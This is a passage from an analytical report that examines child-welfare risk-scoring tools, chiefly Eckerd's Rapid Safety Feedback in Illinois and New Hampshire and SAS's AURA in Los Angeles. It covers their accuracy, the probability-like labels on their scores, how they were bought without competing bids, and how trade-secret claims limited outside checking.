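The last row comes closest to the group that the tool scored, but it includes deaths from illness, accidents and street shootings. When Kane's office published its report, the department had found abuse or neglect in 26 of the 108 deaths from 2017 and was still investigating six.

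None of these counts exactly matches the forecasts. The two fiscal years ran from July 2015 to June 2017, while the two-year forecasts covered May 2016 to about the end of 2019. The counts also leave out severe injuries, and no public count of those for the same children has surfaced. It is therefore impossible to say what share of the 4,100 flags were correct.

Deaths could have made up at most about a quarter of the 3,690. The department investigated no more than 258 deaths in any year from 2000 to 2017. At that rate, it would have investigated about 925 during the 43 months that the forecasts covered. Even if all of those children had been among the 4,100, nearly 2,800 others in the group would have had to suffer severe injuries to reach 3,690.

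The AURA test in Los Angeles gives a rough idea of how common severe events are. About 0.6 percent of the referrals that SAS scored were followed by one within six months. At the same rate, the share over two years would be about 2.25 percent. Eckerd analyzed a little over 150,000 cases in Illinois, 2.25 percent of which is about 3,400. For the Illinois percentages to be right, the 4,100 highest-scoring cases alone would have needed more severe events than that. The comparison is loose because the two places may have defined severe harm differently and the Los Angeles rate is an estimate, but it makes the Illinois percentages very hard to believe.

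The department could have discovered the problem much sooner. A 90 percent risk over two years leaves a 10 percent chance of escaping harm. If the danger is constant, the chance of escaping harm in any six months is 0.1 to the power of ¼, or about 56 percent. If the scores were right, at least 44 percent of these children would have died or been severely injured within six months of being flagged. Nothing in the public record suggests harm on that scale. The 100 percent scores were even easier to check, since a single child who got through two years unhurt would prove them wrong.

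### A ranking labeled as a probability

Eckerd Connects defended its scores by saying they measured a child's resemblance to past victims, not the child's risk. It conceded that the wording on the department's computer portal had been confusing and said it fixed this as soon as it learned of the problem. Until then, staff saw a percentage next to the words "death or serious injury" and had no reason to read it as anything but a probability.

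A child can closely match past victims and still be at low risk. In an invented example, 300 of 150,000 children will later die or be severely injured, and a profile based on a certain combination of facts fits 270 of them, along with 3,830 other children. The profile fits 90 percent of the victims, but fewer than 7 percent of the 4,100 children who fit it will be victims. A caseworker who mistook the first figure for the second would overestimate the danger about fourteenfold. Any profile of a rare event will have this problem.

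The scores do not seem to have been percentile ranks either. If a score of 90 had meant "higher than 90 percent of Illinois cases", a tenth of all cases, or about 15,000, would have scored at least that high, but only about 4,100 did. A caseworker could tell that a score of 95 was worse than 85, but not how much worse, or how likely harm was at either score.

Such a number can mislead staff in two opposite ways. If they believe that a child has a 95 percent chance of being killed or maimed, they will find it hard to justify anything short of removal. But once they have watched a dozen children with such scores come to no harm, they will stop paying attention to the alerts, including accurate ones.

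Eckerd also objected that the 4,100 were less than 3 percent of the cases it had analyzed over two years, and the 369 less than a quarter of 1 percent. Both statements are correct, though The Chronicle of Social Change puts the 4,100 at about 2 percent of the children assessed. These percentages are relevant to workload but not to accuracy, because a tool can flag 3 percent of cases and be wrong about nearly all of them.

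The reply has some merit as an argument about workload. Over two years, 4,100 flags come to fewer than six a day for the whole state, about half of what AURA would have produced in one county. A small team of trained reviewers might have kept up, and Eckerd said it had recommended that arrangement. But the Tribune reported that the alerts overwhelmed caseworkers, many of whom were already overloaded. Kane found that some investigators and intact family workers had caseloads 50 to 100 percent above the prescribed limit.

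### The children it missed

Semaj Crosby and Itachi Boyle were both under two when they died. The department had investigated reports about each of them several times and had referred both for intact family services, but the software flagged neither. The Tribune found other children who had died after reports of maltreatment and whom the tool had not rated high risk. Walker told the paper that the tool "(wasn't) predicting any of the bad cases."

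These deaths count seriously against the tool, but they are not enough to determine its sensitivity, which also depends on how many victims it did flag. Suppose 200 scored children died or were severely injured and the tool flagged 76 percent of them, as AURA did in its test. It would still have missed 48, and a newspaper could easily find several terrible examples among them, just as it could if the tool had missed all 200.

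News coverage also tends to make a tool look worse than it is. Reporters start with deaths that caused a scandal and then check whether the software gave a warning. If a warning leads a caseworker to step in and the child survives, there is no death to report, and the case looks like a false alarm.

Walker may have seen a fuller count, but the published remarks include no total. If "any of the bad cases" was literally true, the tool's sensitivity for those cases was zero. The program had run for only about 19 months, so none of the two-year forecasts made since its launch had covered its full period. A death after a low score was already a definite miss, but some apparent false alarms could still have proved correct in the remaining months.

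Nobody appears to have published a full evaluation of the tool in Illinois. Morisy (2016) filed a public-records request, *Illinois Department of Children and Family Services Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback*, for any validation studies, and the department replied with a letter and two redacted contracts. A basic evaluation would not have been difficult, because the department had the scores and learned of deaths and serious injuries through its own hotline.

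### Whose data was at fault?

Eckerd blamed the state's data for the tool's failures, saying that "the results would have been different" with more accurate information. The department acknowledged multiple errors. The table separates faults in the data from faults in how staff received the scores.

| Fault | Who was responsible | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data-entry errors and missing information | The department | The Tribune found several errors in both Semaj Crosby's and Itachi Boyle's files |
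| Erased records of unfounded allegations | The state, whose rules required it | The department considered asking legislators to let it keep them |
| No links to cases about siblings or other adults in the home | Mainly the department; Eckerd built scores on the unlinked files | The department set out to change how it indexed and linked investigations |
| Similarity scores worded as probabilities | Eckerd | Eckerd admitted the wording was confusing and changed it |
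| Alerts sent to untrained caseworkers | The department, by Eckerd's account | Eckerd said it recommended trained reviewers instead |

It is hardest to say who was responsible for the missing links. The Associated Press described them as a failing of the program, but the department's plan to reorganize its own files suggests that the problem started in those files. Even so, Eckerd could have found it before launch by checking whether the software brought up every child in a few dozen families.

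Kane investigated the death of a one-year-old girl who died of dehydration while the department had an open investigation into her family. Hotline calls about her twin sister's medical care had led to that investigation. The department's investigator went to an old address, found that the family had moved, and recorded the trip as a meeting with them. It is unclear whether Rapid Safety Feedback scored either twin. If it did, a model that looked only at the girl's own file could have missed the reports about her sister, and even a model that linked the twins would have counted a meeting that never took place.

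The erased allegations are a harder problem. Erasing unfounded reports protects people, but it also removes information that helps to predict later reports. Of the 108 deaths that Kane's office reviewed for 2017, it classed 33 under an unfounded investigation in the previous year and only eight under one that had confirmed abuse or neglect. Kane's staff could still find those 33 investigations, so the department had not erased them immediately, but a model could not have used any older ones that the department had erased.

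Keeping every unfounded report would also preserve malicious ones. In another of Kane's cases, a mother had been through four unfounded neglect investigations in four months. The same person had made all four reports, and officials suspected harassment. Later that year the mother's four-month-old baby suffocated while sleeping beside her, and the coroner classed the death as an accident. Doctors found a healed fracture in the baby's forearm and bruises on a sibling, and the department held the mother responsible for both. The four reports alone could not have shown a model whether the mother was being harassed or was a danger to her children.

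Eckerd was probably right that better records would have changed some scores. Semaj Crosby or Itachi Boyle might have been flagged if the sibling and household cases had been attached. But even with complete records, the score would have measured similarity rather than probability, and the extra history might also have pushed many other children above 90 and produced more alerts.

### Walker's decision

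Walker called the technology unreliable and did not renew the $366,000 contract. The department planned to link investigations in its records and perhaps keep unproven allegations, rather than look for a replacement. Walker evidently saw the records as part of the problem too.

Other accounts add motives that Walker did not mention in his published remarks. The Chronicle of Social Change reported that one apparent reason was that Illinois had awarded the contract without competing bids under Walker's predecessor. Child Welfare Monitor's *A potentially lifesaving algorithm in Allegheny County, PA* states that Illinois ended the contract because the tool's owners refused to share its details. The algorithm was proprietary, but none of the news accounts of the decision gives that as a reason. *Predicting Harm, Managing Risk* (Shapiro and Snyder, 2025), a business-school teaching case about Walker's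 choice, describes a system that tied up scarce resources while children still suffered horrific violence that social workers had not expected. Students use the case to think about setting clear objectives for a model and training the staff who will use it.

The alerts gave Walker a stronger reason to stop using the tool than the missed deaths did. Caseworkers were getting percentages that the vendor would not defend as probabilities, and there was no published evidence that the warnings had protected anyone. The department could have removed the percentages, kept the ranking, and sent only the highest-scoring files to trained reviewers. This would have fixed the wording and spared front-line caseworkers the alerts. But it would have been worth doing only if the ranking was good, and Illinois had published no evidence that it was.

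## How were these tools bought?

Eckerd sold Rapid Safety Feedback on its record in Hillsborough County, Florida, which includes Tampa. The record was a count of child deaths over about three years, which could not show whether the tool worked. At least ten other states still adopted the tool or prepared to, and in most cases a foundation paid the startup costs. Illinois and New Hampshire used public money and took no competing bids.

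### Nine deaths in Hillsborough County

From 2009 to 2011, nine children under three died of maltreatment in Hillsborough County, eight of them in families that already had an open child-protection case. Florida hires private organizations to run foster care and related services, and a state official said the deaths "were the driving force" for replacing the one in Hillsborough (Florida's Children First, *Death toll rises to nine on Hillsborough Kids' watch*). Eckerd took over in July 2012 on a contract worth $65.5 million a year. The head of Florida's child-welfare department said Eckerd had also given the better presentation (Florida's Children First, *Eckerd Youth Alternatives gets child protection contract in Hillsborough County*).

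Eckerd's staff studied the nine deaths and then reviewed all of the county's roughly 1,500 open cases. They listed nine casework practices, such as good safety plans and frequent home visits, that they thought could prevent a death. Mindshare built the software that chose which cases to check. It looked for 15 facts that often preceded serious harm, including a child under three, young parents, a parent's partner living in the home and a history of substance abuse, according to Route Fifty's *Saving children, one algorithm at a time* (2016).

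The program started in January 2013. The software searched the county's records every day, and a reviewer who did not handle the case read each flagged file. If the reviewer found a problem, the caseworker and supervisor had to meet with the reviewer the same day. The reviewer then followed the case until the risk factors were gone, the agency closed it or the child turned three. By the end of 2015, reviewers had completed more than 2,000 reviews.

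The main claim for the program is that there were no maltreatment deaths "in the population served by Eckerd" in the three years after the launch. Eckerd's senior quality director made this claim in testimony to a U.S. House subcommittee, *The Heroin Epidemic and Parental Substance Abuse* (Lindert, 2016).

### Why the quiet years proved little

Agencies tend to look for a new tool after their worst years. Those years are partly due to bad luck, so the years that follow usually look better whatever the agency does.

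If deaths happen independently at a steady average rate, the chance of seeing none in a given period is e^(−*m*), where *m* is the expected number. If Hillsborough's worst years were normal, nine deaths would be expected in three years, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 8,000. Three years without a death is much weaker evidence that something changed if the county's usual rate was lower. The chance is 5 percent at one such death a year and 22 percent at one every two years.

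Luck may not be the whole explanation. If a county averaged one death a year, it would see nine or more in only about one of every 260 three-year periods. But Florida has 67 counties, and Hillsborough drew attention because it had the most deaths in so short a time.

Even if the danger to children fell, the software was only one of several possible causes. A new organization had taken over the county's cases and read every open file before the software started. The Chronicle of Social Change reported in 2015 that the county had also added many child abuse investigators the year before. The program combined a model with file reviews and coaching, and reviewers who read the files of all children under three might have done just as well without the model.

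Lindert's claim also covered fewer children than it seemed to. Four infants died in Hillsborough in 2015, according to a footnote in a federal commission's report that Lindert attached to the testimony. Two died while the sheriff's office was still investigating, before Eckerd was responsible for the case. The other two died in unsafe sleeping conditions, and investigators did not substantiate abuse or neglect. The Chicago Tribune later counted at least five children who died under Eckerd's supervision in 2015 and 2016, including one whose foster mother faced a murder charge. Eckerd replied that four of the deaths were accidental or natural and that the fifth child, who was in foster care, had never had a Rapid Safety Feedback review.

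These exclusions are reasonable for judging the reviews, since a review can't protect a child who never gets one. But they make the record a poor guide for a state that wants fewer children to die. A broader count, of investigated deaths among Hillsborough children with current or past case management, stayed steady from 2009 to 2018 apart from a high of six in 2015, according to the Florida Department of Children and Families' *FY 18/19 Desk Review* (2019). That count also includes deaths not caused by abuse, so it could hide a fall in killings.

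Other states were buying a different model from Florida's, since Eckerd said it would tailor the risk factors and review questions to each place. Illinois used the tool on investigations. Eckerd's Florida record left out two of the 2015 deaths, both at the investigation stage.

### From free pilot to public contract

Eckerd gave Connecticut its first year of Rapid Safety Feedback for free, and Casey Family Programs, a foundation that works on foster care, agreed to pay for the second. Outside funding was common. The Chronicle of Social Change's *Rapid Safety Feedback's Rapid Ascent* lists ten states that were using the tool or preparing to: Alaska, Connecticut, Florida, Illinois, Indiana, Louisiana, Maine, Ohio, Oklahoma and Tennessee. Only Illinois and Ohio were paying for their own development. In the other states, Casey Family Programs, the National Foundation for Youth or both had paid.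 New Hampshire, which is not on that list, also started with Casey's money.

A free pilot lets an agency with little money try a tool before committing to it. It also lets the agency skip the step where someone would normally ask for evidence, because there are no bids to compare and often no vote on spending. By the time the pilot ends, the agency has connected its records to the vendor's software and trained its reviewers in the vendor's method. That gives it good practical reasons to keep the vendor, even if nobody has measured how well the tool predicts.

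Some of the tool's funding and praise also came from the same sources. The federal Commission to Eliminate Child Abuse and Neglect Fatalities featured the tool in its 2016 report, though it said it did not endorse any specific product. Its chairman, David Sanders, was a vice president of Casey Family Programs. Lindert told Congress that Eckerd was working with Casey on an "independent evaluation" of whether other places could repeat the Florida results. A foundation may reasonably pay for something its staff believe in, but Casey could not give states an outside opinion of the tool.

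### The Illinois award

Illinois bought Rapid Safety Feedback without a free stage first. George Sheldon, who became director of the state's Department of Children and Family Services in 2015, made the tool central to his reform plans and gave Eckerd the work without competing bids. Most accounts put the price at $366,000, but an earlier Tribune story, partly reprinted in *DCFS says it's scrapping predictive analytics program* (Miller, 2017), gives $375,000.

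Sheldon had run Florida's child-welfare department until 2011 and worked closely with Eckerd there. Mindshare's website carried his endorsement. In Illinois he hired Jody Grutza, Eckerd's chief external relations officer, for a $125,000 senior job. Grutza did not supervise the Eckerd contract, and returned to a top position at Eckerd after a year. *Illinois Dumps George Sheldon's 'Failed' Predictive Analytics Program* (Sunshine State News, 2017) relays these details from the Tribune's reporting. In its contract papers, Eckerd had told Illinois that its method had "remarkable" results and had virtually eliminated abuse-related deaths among the Hillsborough children in its care.

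In July 2017, two Illinois inspectors general concluded that the department had mismanaged the Eckerd deal by processing it as a grant when it was really a no-bid contract. As a grant, the deal was not subject to the state's open-bidding rules, so nobody could tell whether a local company would have done the work for less. The governor's office accepted the findings, and Sheldon called them "fair," according to WBEZ's *Report Says Ex-director Mismanaged Illinois Welfare Agency*.

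The same report found that Sheldon had broken conflict-of-interest rules, but that finding concerned a different company, Five Points (Kraft and Allen, 2017, *OEIG Slams DCFS and Former Director George Sheldon*). A defender told a Florida newspaper that Sheldon had gained nothing personally from any of the Florida contracts, and Sheldon said it made sense to turn to experts he already trusted.

The price was not obviously inflated. The federal commission put the usual cost at about $200,000 to start and $90,000 a year after that, or $380,000 for a start-up and two years of fees. By avoiding competition, Illinois lost a chance to make Eckerd defend its Florida record against rivals who had a reason to look for flaws in it. Los Angeles County, by contrast, planned to seek competing bids before it used any model on live cases.

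### What New Hampshire paid for

New Hampshire's purchase is easier to examine because the governor and an elected Executive Council must approve such contracts, and the documents are public. Casey Family Programs had brought the tool to the state under a 2017 agreement. Staff began using it in May 2018, and every district office had joined by December. When Casey stopped paying, the New Hampshire Department of Health and Human Services (2019) asked to pay for the tool itself, at $108,000 a year for two years. It expected between 596 and 964 children a year to benefit, which works out to between $112 and $181 per child.

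New Hampshire's department requested a "sole source" contract, meaning one without competing bids, because Eckerd had developed the program and it ran on Mindshare's proprietary software. This reasoning is circular because it assumes the state had to buy Rapid Safety Feedback, which only Eckerd could sell, when the state needed a way to choose which cases to review. By 2019, other agencies had models built by universities or their own staff, and New York City had one for this purpose. New Hampshire could have described the job and let others propose ways to do it. The best argument against doing so is that the contract was small, and a competition might have taken a lot of staff time and interrupted a program already running.

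The table below compares the contract's scope of services, performance measures and deliverables with what a buyer would need to judge the model.

| What a buyer would need | What New Hampshire's contract required |
|---|---|
| Accuracy figures, such as sensitivity and precision | None |
| Documentation of the model | None; the algorithms stayed the vendor's confidential property |
| Independent validation | None; Eckerd itself visited every quarter to check that reviewers followed its method |
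| A measurable standard for the predictions | None; Eckerd had to meet a recommendation from a 2016 review and help the state with a federal improvement plan |
| Reports on results | The department had to report the results it observed |

The closest thing to an accuracy check in the contract was a "cross tabulation of all findings from the historical data set." The contract did not require this tabulation to compare scores with later outcomes, or to include cases that Mindshare had left out when building the model. Eckerd's quarterly visits were meant to check how consistently different reviewers judged the files, which tests the reviewers rather than the model. Eckerd could also use the state's records to improve its product.

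New Hampshire's contract avoided one of Illinois's mistakes by requiring trained reviewers with no responsibility for the case, whereas Illinois had sent alerts to untrained caseworkers. But it repeated another by presenting the tool as a measure of the chance of harm. The contract, which Eckerd's president signed, defined the tool as a way to identify cases with "the highest probability of a serious injury or death." Eighteen months earlier, after the Illinois dispute, Eckerd had insisted that its scores measured resemblance to past victims, not the chance of harm.

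The New Hampshire Department of Health and Human Services (2021) asked to extend the contract to June 2023 at the same price, bringing the total to $432,000. It labeled the extension sole source partly because state rules required that label for any amendment to a sole-source contract. The amendment replaced the list of deliverables, which had set deadlines for training and the months for Eckerd's visits, with the word "Reserved." Eckerd still had to provide training and visits, but the visits could now be as few as two a year. The amendment added no requirement to measure accuracy.

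### A "strong correlation" with findings

New Hampshire gave one piece of evidence that Rapid Safety Feedback worked. In 2019 the department wrote that it had already seen a "strong correlation" between the tool and "finding rates" (the rates at which allegations were substantiated), and that this showed the tool was identifying the right children. It gave no figure for the correlation. In 2021, when the program was nearly three years old, the department repeated the claim in almost the same words, again without a figure, and still called the results "preliminary."

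Even a high figure would not have been conclusive, because a flag changes how the agency handles a case. A reviewer reads the file and coaches the caseworker, who may then find more by visiting more often and asking harder questions. A caseworker who knows that software flagged a family may also interpret an ambiguous bruise differently.

Suppose investigators normally confirm maltreatment in 10 percent of cases, and a tool flags 200 of 1,000 cases at random. If the extra attention given to flagged cases raises their confirmation rate to 15 percent, investigators will confirm maltreatment in 30 of the 200 flagged cases and 80 of the other 800. The rate will be one and a half times as high among flagged cases, even though the flags contained no information.

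There was evidence of this risk in New Hampshire. Just before mentioning the correlation, the department described the program's results as promising "in terms of safety interventions, findings" and the length of investigations. If the program was changing findings, the department could not use them as an independent check on the scores. It could have avoided the problem by scoring investigations that ended before May 2018, because no worker had seen a flag by then.

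The correlation was also with confirmed maltreatment, which is the wrong outcome for a tool that New Hampshire bought to prevent deaths and severe injuries. Investigators confirm maltreatment far more often than children die of it, so a model could be good at identifying chronic neglect, which produces many findings, and still miss an infant who is about to be badly injured.

### What became of the tool

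The table lists the endings reported in the American Civil Liberties Union's 2021 survey. For states with no recorded decision to stop, it gives the last dated sign of use or interest.

| State | Who paid at first | Last dated evidence | Documented ending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | Foundations | Stopped in 2018 | Yes; the state had trouble putting it into practice and questioned the results |
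| Oklahoma | Foundations | Pilot in one county, over by 2021 | Yes, but without a stated reason |
| Connecticut | Eckerd, then Casey | Eckerd named it as a user in December 2017 | No |
| Maine | Foundations | Eckerd named it as a user in December 2017 | No |
| Nevada | Unclear | Eckerd was working to bring the tool there in July 2015 | No, and it is unclear whether the state ever used it |
| New Hampshire | Casey, then the state | Contract extension to June 2023 | No |

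Nevada is missing from the lists of states that Eckerd gave in 2016 and 2017, so the plan may not have gone ahead. New Hampshire's original contract allowed two more years after June 2023, but it is unclear whether the state used them. Connecticut and Maine may have dropped the tool without announcing it, or kept it for years.

Eckerd had named Indiana as a user of its Rapid Safety Feedback tool, but the state's Family and Social Services Administration had no relevant documents when Lipton asked about it in *Predictive analytics at family agencies (featuring Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback)*. The lack of records is weak evidence about whether Indiana used the tool, because a different state department handles child protection there.

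Eckerd's exit from foster care in the Tampa Bay area, announced in 2021, had nothing to do with the software. Florida accused Eckerd of endangering children in its care, while Eckerd blamed inadequate funding, according to WUSF's *DCF and Eckerd Connects are ending child welfare contracts*.

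## What did secrecy stop people from checking?

New Hampshire's contract kept Rapid Safety Feedback's algorithms confidential, and officials in Los Angeles County called SAS's method proprietary. But an agency can count a tool's errors without seeing its formula, as Los Angeles County did with AURA. Secrecy makes it much harder to find out why the tool made those errors, to fix it, or to explain a score to a parent.

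### What vendors and agencies kept hidden

A vendor or agency can disclose some parts of a risk model and withhold others. The inputs are the facts about a family that the model considers, and the weights determine how much each fact raises or lowers the score. The code calculates the score. The training data are the past cases the builders used to set the weights, and the validation results show how well the scores matched later events. The vendor or agency can also disclose or withhold a family's own score.

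| Item | AURA | Rapid Safety Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The county knew which records it supplied; the public learned some of the factors | Agencies knew which records they supplied; the public learned some of the factors |
| Weights and code | Only SAS staff knew them | The vendors held them; it is unclear whether any agency saw them in confidence |
| Training data | The county's own records, closed to the public | Agencies' own records, closed to the public |
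| Validation results | The county had SAS's slides; the press published the main counts | No accuracy figures published; unclear whether agencies had any |
| A family's own score | No caseworker or family saw one, because the county never used AURA on live cases | Illinois caseworkers saw scores; there is no sign that families did |

A column on WitnessLA, a Los Angeles news site, called AURA's contents a secret and said nobody outside SAS knew exactly how the algorithm worked. County officials told KPCC much the same about how it worked, but some of the contents were public. KPCC reported that the model gave weight to a child being under five or male, and to parents being very young, mentally ill or abusing drugs or alcohol. The Chronicle of Social Change's *Uncharted Waters* listed the main kinds of records SAS used. Neither could report how much each factor counted. Without that information,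 outsiders could not check whether a parent's recovery would count for as much as the addiction had, a question Matt Harris raised at the 2015 forum.

Some of Rapid Safety Feedback's inputs were also public and varied by state. In Florida, according to Samant and colleagues, the tool selected children under four whose household had an earlier investigation and whose current case involved substance misuse and family violence. A caseworker could apply that rule without software. New Hampshire's factors included the number and frequency of earlier assessments, the type of allegation, the child's age and who lived in the home.

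Caseworkers in Illinois could see the scores, but the state's portal mislabeled them as probabilities. One accurate sentence explaining the scores would have helped caseworkers more than access to the model's weights or source code.

Families had the least information. Samant and colleagues found in 2021 that agencies did not tell families when or how a tool had influenced a decision to investigate them, so parents who didn't know a score existed couldn't ask what went into it.

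### What three states released

Journalists and researchers tried to get more through public-records laws. In December 2016, Morisy, a co-founder of the records-request website MuckRock, asked Illinois for the source code, the training data, instructions for staff, correspondence with the vendors, and any study of whether the tool over- or underestimated risk. Morisy also asked for the five most recent sets of inputs and the scores they had produced, with legally protected details removed. The department sent back a letter and redacted contracts for two fiscal years, but no code, scores or validation study. It is unclear whether the department withheld a study, Eckerd kept it, or nobody did one.

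Illinois did release scores to another requester. The Chicago Tribune obtained internal child-tracking data under state public-records laws, according to the part of its story that Miller reprinted. The Tribune used the data to count the 4,100 children with scores of 90 or higher, and that count damaged the tool's public reputation more than anything in the contracts did.

In Connecticut, an earlier request by Morisy produced a "logic model", a chart of a program's planned steps and intended results. One step was to build a Mindshare database and share data with it, supported by the department's own technology staff, who presumably knew which records they were sending. Brauneis (2016) followed up in *Connecticut Department of Children and Families*, asking for correspondence about the database and about how the state had chosen the tool. The department said it was checking what it had, but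 the request's public page shows no files and no later answer.

In the records request *Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback aggregate data*, Feathers (2021) asked Maine for any documents explaining how the tool weighted its variables, and for the number of children at each risk level by race, gender and disability. The request quoted Maine's contract, which made the department the sole owner of all data associated with Eckerd's web portal. The department replied that it didn't have the data because it no longer used the model and had therefore lost access to the portal. It didn't say when or why it had stopped using the model.

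Maine formally owned the scores but had apparently kept no copy. Unless Eckerd still had the data and handed it over, the state could no longer work out how often the tool had been wrong, or whether it had scored Black and white children differently. Publishing the code at that point would not have been enough, because recreating the scores would also have required the original inputs.

The reply also omitted the yearly counts of substantiated abuse and neglect cases by race, gender and disability that Feathers had requested. A child-protection agency should be able to produce those from its own case records, even without a vendor's portal.

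Brauneis's request was part of a larger test of public-records laws. *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City*, by Brauneis and Goodman, describes 42 requests in 23 states about six predictive programs. They rarely received enough information to evaluate a program. Overbroad trade-secret claims were one obstacle, but Brauneis and Goodman concluded that a bigger one was that governments often had few useful records of how the algorithms had been built and tested. Stronger disclosure laws would not provide a validation study if the agency had never asked for one.

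### Measuring errors without the formula

Los Angeles County calculated AURA's false alarms with simple arithmetic, but the counts came from SAS. To check those counts, the county would have needed the individual scores, its own records of what happened to the children, and a way to match the two, since DCFS had replaced the families' names with numbers before giving SAS the records.

An agency with matched scores and outcomes can calculate sensitivity and precision, test whether a score of 90 means a 90 percent risk, and compare errors between groups. Nash cited the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica's study of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9 percent of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5 percent of white defendants. ProPublica calculated these rates without the formula, using the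 scores, each defendant's race and records of later arrests.

The scores by race that Feathers requested from Maine could have shown whether the tool rated one group higher, but not whether it was wrong about that group more often. To check that, the department would have had to link each child's score to what happened later.

An agency can correct even a misleading scale without seeing how the model works. Illinois could have looked up what percentage of children with scores between 90 and 100 had come to serious harm, and shown staff that percentage instead of the vendor's number. This would have made the scores less misleading, but it would not have improved the ranking.

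Finding the cause of an error is harder. Eckerd Connects blamed Illinois's data for the tool's failures. Only someone able to run the model could have tested this by correcting the files of Semaj Crosby and Itachi Boyle, the two toddlers whose deaths the tool had not anticipated, and scoring them again. A sharp rise in their scores would have meant that the state's records were largely to blame, while scores that stayed low would have meant that the model was. Eckerd's public reply did not report any such test, so the dispute over who was at fault stayed unresolved.

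A tool can have a good error rate and still use information it shouldn't, so its inputs need a separate check. Suppose a state requires its agency to erase unfounded allegations after a few years, but a vendor's database keeps the old copies. Using them might make the predictions more accurate, so an accuracy check would make the violation look like an improvement. To find the violation, the agency would need to see the list of inputs and where each one came from. Even that list might not reveal every problem, since a permitted input such as enrollment in a public benefit can stand in for poverty.

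An agency that can't see a model's code could still test it by entering invented families that differ in a single fact, such as whether the mother once had drug treatment, and comparing their scores. With enough of these comparisons, it could estimate many of the weights. But the vendor has to allow the tests, and they can miss a factor that affects the score only in combination with others. To change the weights or retrain the model on better records, the agency would still need the design or the vendor's cooperation.

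### The other "black box" in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County kept SDM even though Nash's memo called it a "black box" too. Neither SDM's users nor outside evaluators could check whether its hidden weights were biased.

Unlike AURA, SDM had a long record of use. All 58 California counties used it, and the state had paid its developer to follow up on the families SDM had rated. The table shows what happened to those families within 18 months.

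| SDM risk level | Investigated again | Maltreatment substantiated | Child removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16.9% | 5.2% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | 31.3% | 11.3% | 4.4% |
| High | 43.3% | 17.8% | 8.8% |
| Very high | 49.4% | 22.9% | 13.4% |

The ratings separate families by risk, whatever the weights are. But the developer evaluated its own product, as SAS did with AURA, and the study covered the whole state rather than Los Angeles specifically. Nash also cited independent researchers who had found SDM valid and reliable when agencies trained and supervised their staff well.

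SDM also had a high false discovery rate, even though it predicted a much more common outcome than AURA did. Agencies did not substantiate maltreatment in the following 18 months for 77 percent of the families SDM rated very high risk.

Nash's staff also used county records to compare SDM's ratings with the worst outcomes in Los Angeles. Among rated children who died, 142 had been rated high or very high and 112 low or moderate. If a rating of high or above counts as a flag, SDM flagged 56 percent of these children. For critical incidents the figure was 62 percent. These percentages are rough measures of sensitivity. The analysis couldn't measure precision because it left out all the children with high ratings who came to no serious harm. Workers had also completed the risk questionnaire for only about half of the referrals with unfounded allegations.

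Similarly, researchers can compare SDM with a rival tool without seeing SDM's weights. The Centre for Social Data Analytics' *California Child Welfare Predictive Risk Model Proof of Concept* reports that a statistical model was more accurate than SDM's risk questionnaire at identifying children who would have chronic or intensive involvement with child protection. The Centre helped develop the statistical model, so this was another test by an interested party, but the only SDM data it needed were the risk levels.

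Secrecy still did SDM some harm. Many workers doubted that it was valid or useful, and some believed its hidden weights were unfair to poor families. Nash thought this distrust might be SDM's most troubling weakness, because it affected how workers filled in the forms and read the results. Workers who suspected the tool was biased had no way to check whether they were right about the weights, and they felt justified in relying on their own judgment instead.

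Workers had other complaints that open weights would not have fixed. They said the questions oversimplified families and focused too narrowly on the caregiver. Several used SDM only because they had to, and some said it did not help them learn what to ask a family. A county review of 726 deaths and critical incidents found that only 17 percent of the reports mentioned SDM. The most common problem reviewers identified was that workers had used it inaccurately, followed by not using it when required.

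Nash therefore wanted the county to retrain its staff. He also wanted SDM's owner to disclose enough about the algorithms for outsiders to test them and to run a validity study in Los Angeles or a similar place. He could have recommended the same for AURA, but dropping it would not disrupt anyone's work, whereas he saw no strong alternative to SDM.

Child Welfare Monitor attributes the end of the Illinois program to the owners' refusal to share details, but the refusal may have mattered mainly because the tool had already failed. An agency can use a secret formula for years if it trusts the results, but once the results look bad, it has little reason to believe the vendor's explanation if it can't check the formula.

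### The case for trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Public-records laws commonly exempt trade secrets, and vendors have some good reasons to want the exemption. Without it, a rival could get a model's code through a records request, copy it, and offer the next state a lower price because it hadn't paid to develop the model. A small vendor with one main product might then have no reason to build it.

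This argument is strongest for the code and the model-building methods. It is weaker for the weights, at least when a vendor fits its model to each customer. Eckerd told states that it would tailor the risk factors to each place, so a competitor could not simply reuse the Florida weights in Illinois, though they might be a useful start. The argument hardly applies to validation results. Knowing that a tool flagged 171 of 225 severe events does not help a rival build one. It might help the rival win a contract, but the law protects valuable methods and does not shield vendors from unflattering comparisons.

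Vendors can also argue that people would manipulate a model they understood. Nash's memo gives this some support, because he warned that workers could skew their SDM answers to support a conclusion they had already reached. Published weights would make that easier. But a predictive model is harder to manipulate because it uses stored records. A parent who learns that earlier referrals raise the score can't erase them, and nobody can change a child's age. Workers could still alter what they enter in the future, which is a reason to audit the entries.

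A vendor could also let the agency and an independent tester examine the code under a confidentiality agreement, while the agency publishes the inputs and the error rates. This would keep the code from competitors and still let the agency and the tester look for improper inputs. It would help parents less, because they would have to trust the tester and could not check their own scores.

### Can a parent contest a score?

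The U.S. Constitution's guarantee of due process generally requires the government to give parents notice and a fair chance to respond before it takes custody of their child. Nash noted a fear that parents would be less able to dispute a finding that looked scientific. Samant and colleagues asked whether parents could challenge their scores and argued that agencies should give them a way to do so.

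A parent could object to a risk score for several reasons. To check whether the file contains another person's arrest, the parent needs to see the inputs. Checking whether the model counts an old addiction too heavily requires the weights. The agency could also misunderstand the score. In Illinois, some parents' files carried a "99% probability" rating that was not a probability, and a lawyer for one of those parents would have needed to know that.

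In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), teachers challenged a school district's use of performance scores in decisions about their jobs. SAS, the company that built AURA, produced the scores and kept the calculations secret. A federal court in Texas found that the teachers had no meaningful way to check whether their scores were correct, and allowed their claim of unfair procedure to go to trial. It rejected their argument that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational basis for decisions, because the Constitution lets governments use imprecise methods. The court did not order SAS to reveal its secrets, reasoning that if a secret formula made fair procedure impossible, the remedy was to stop the district from using it that way. The two sides settled before trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could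 not verify.

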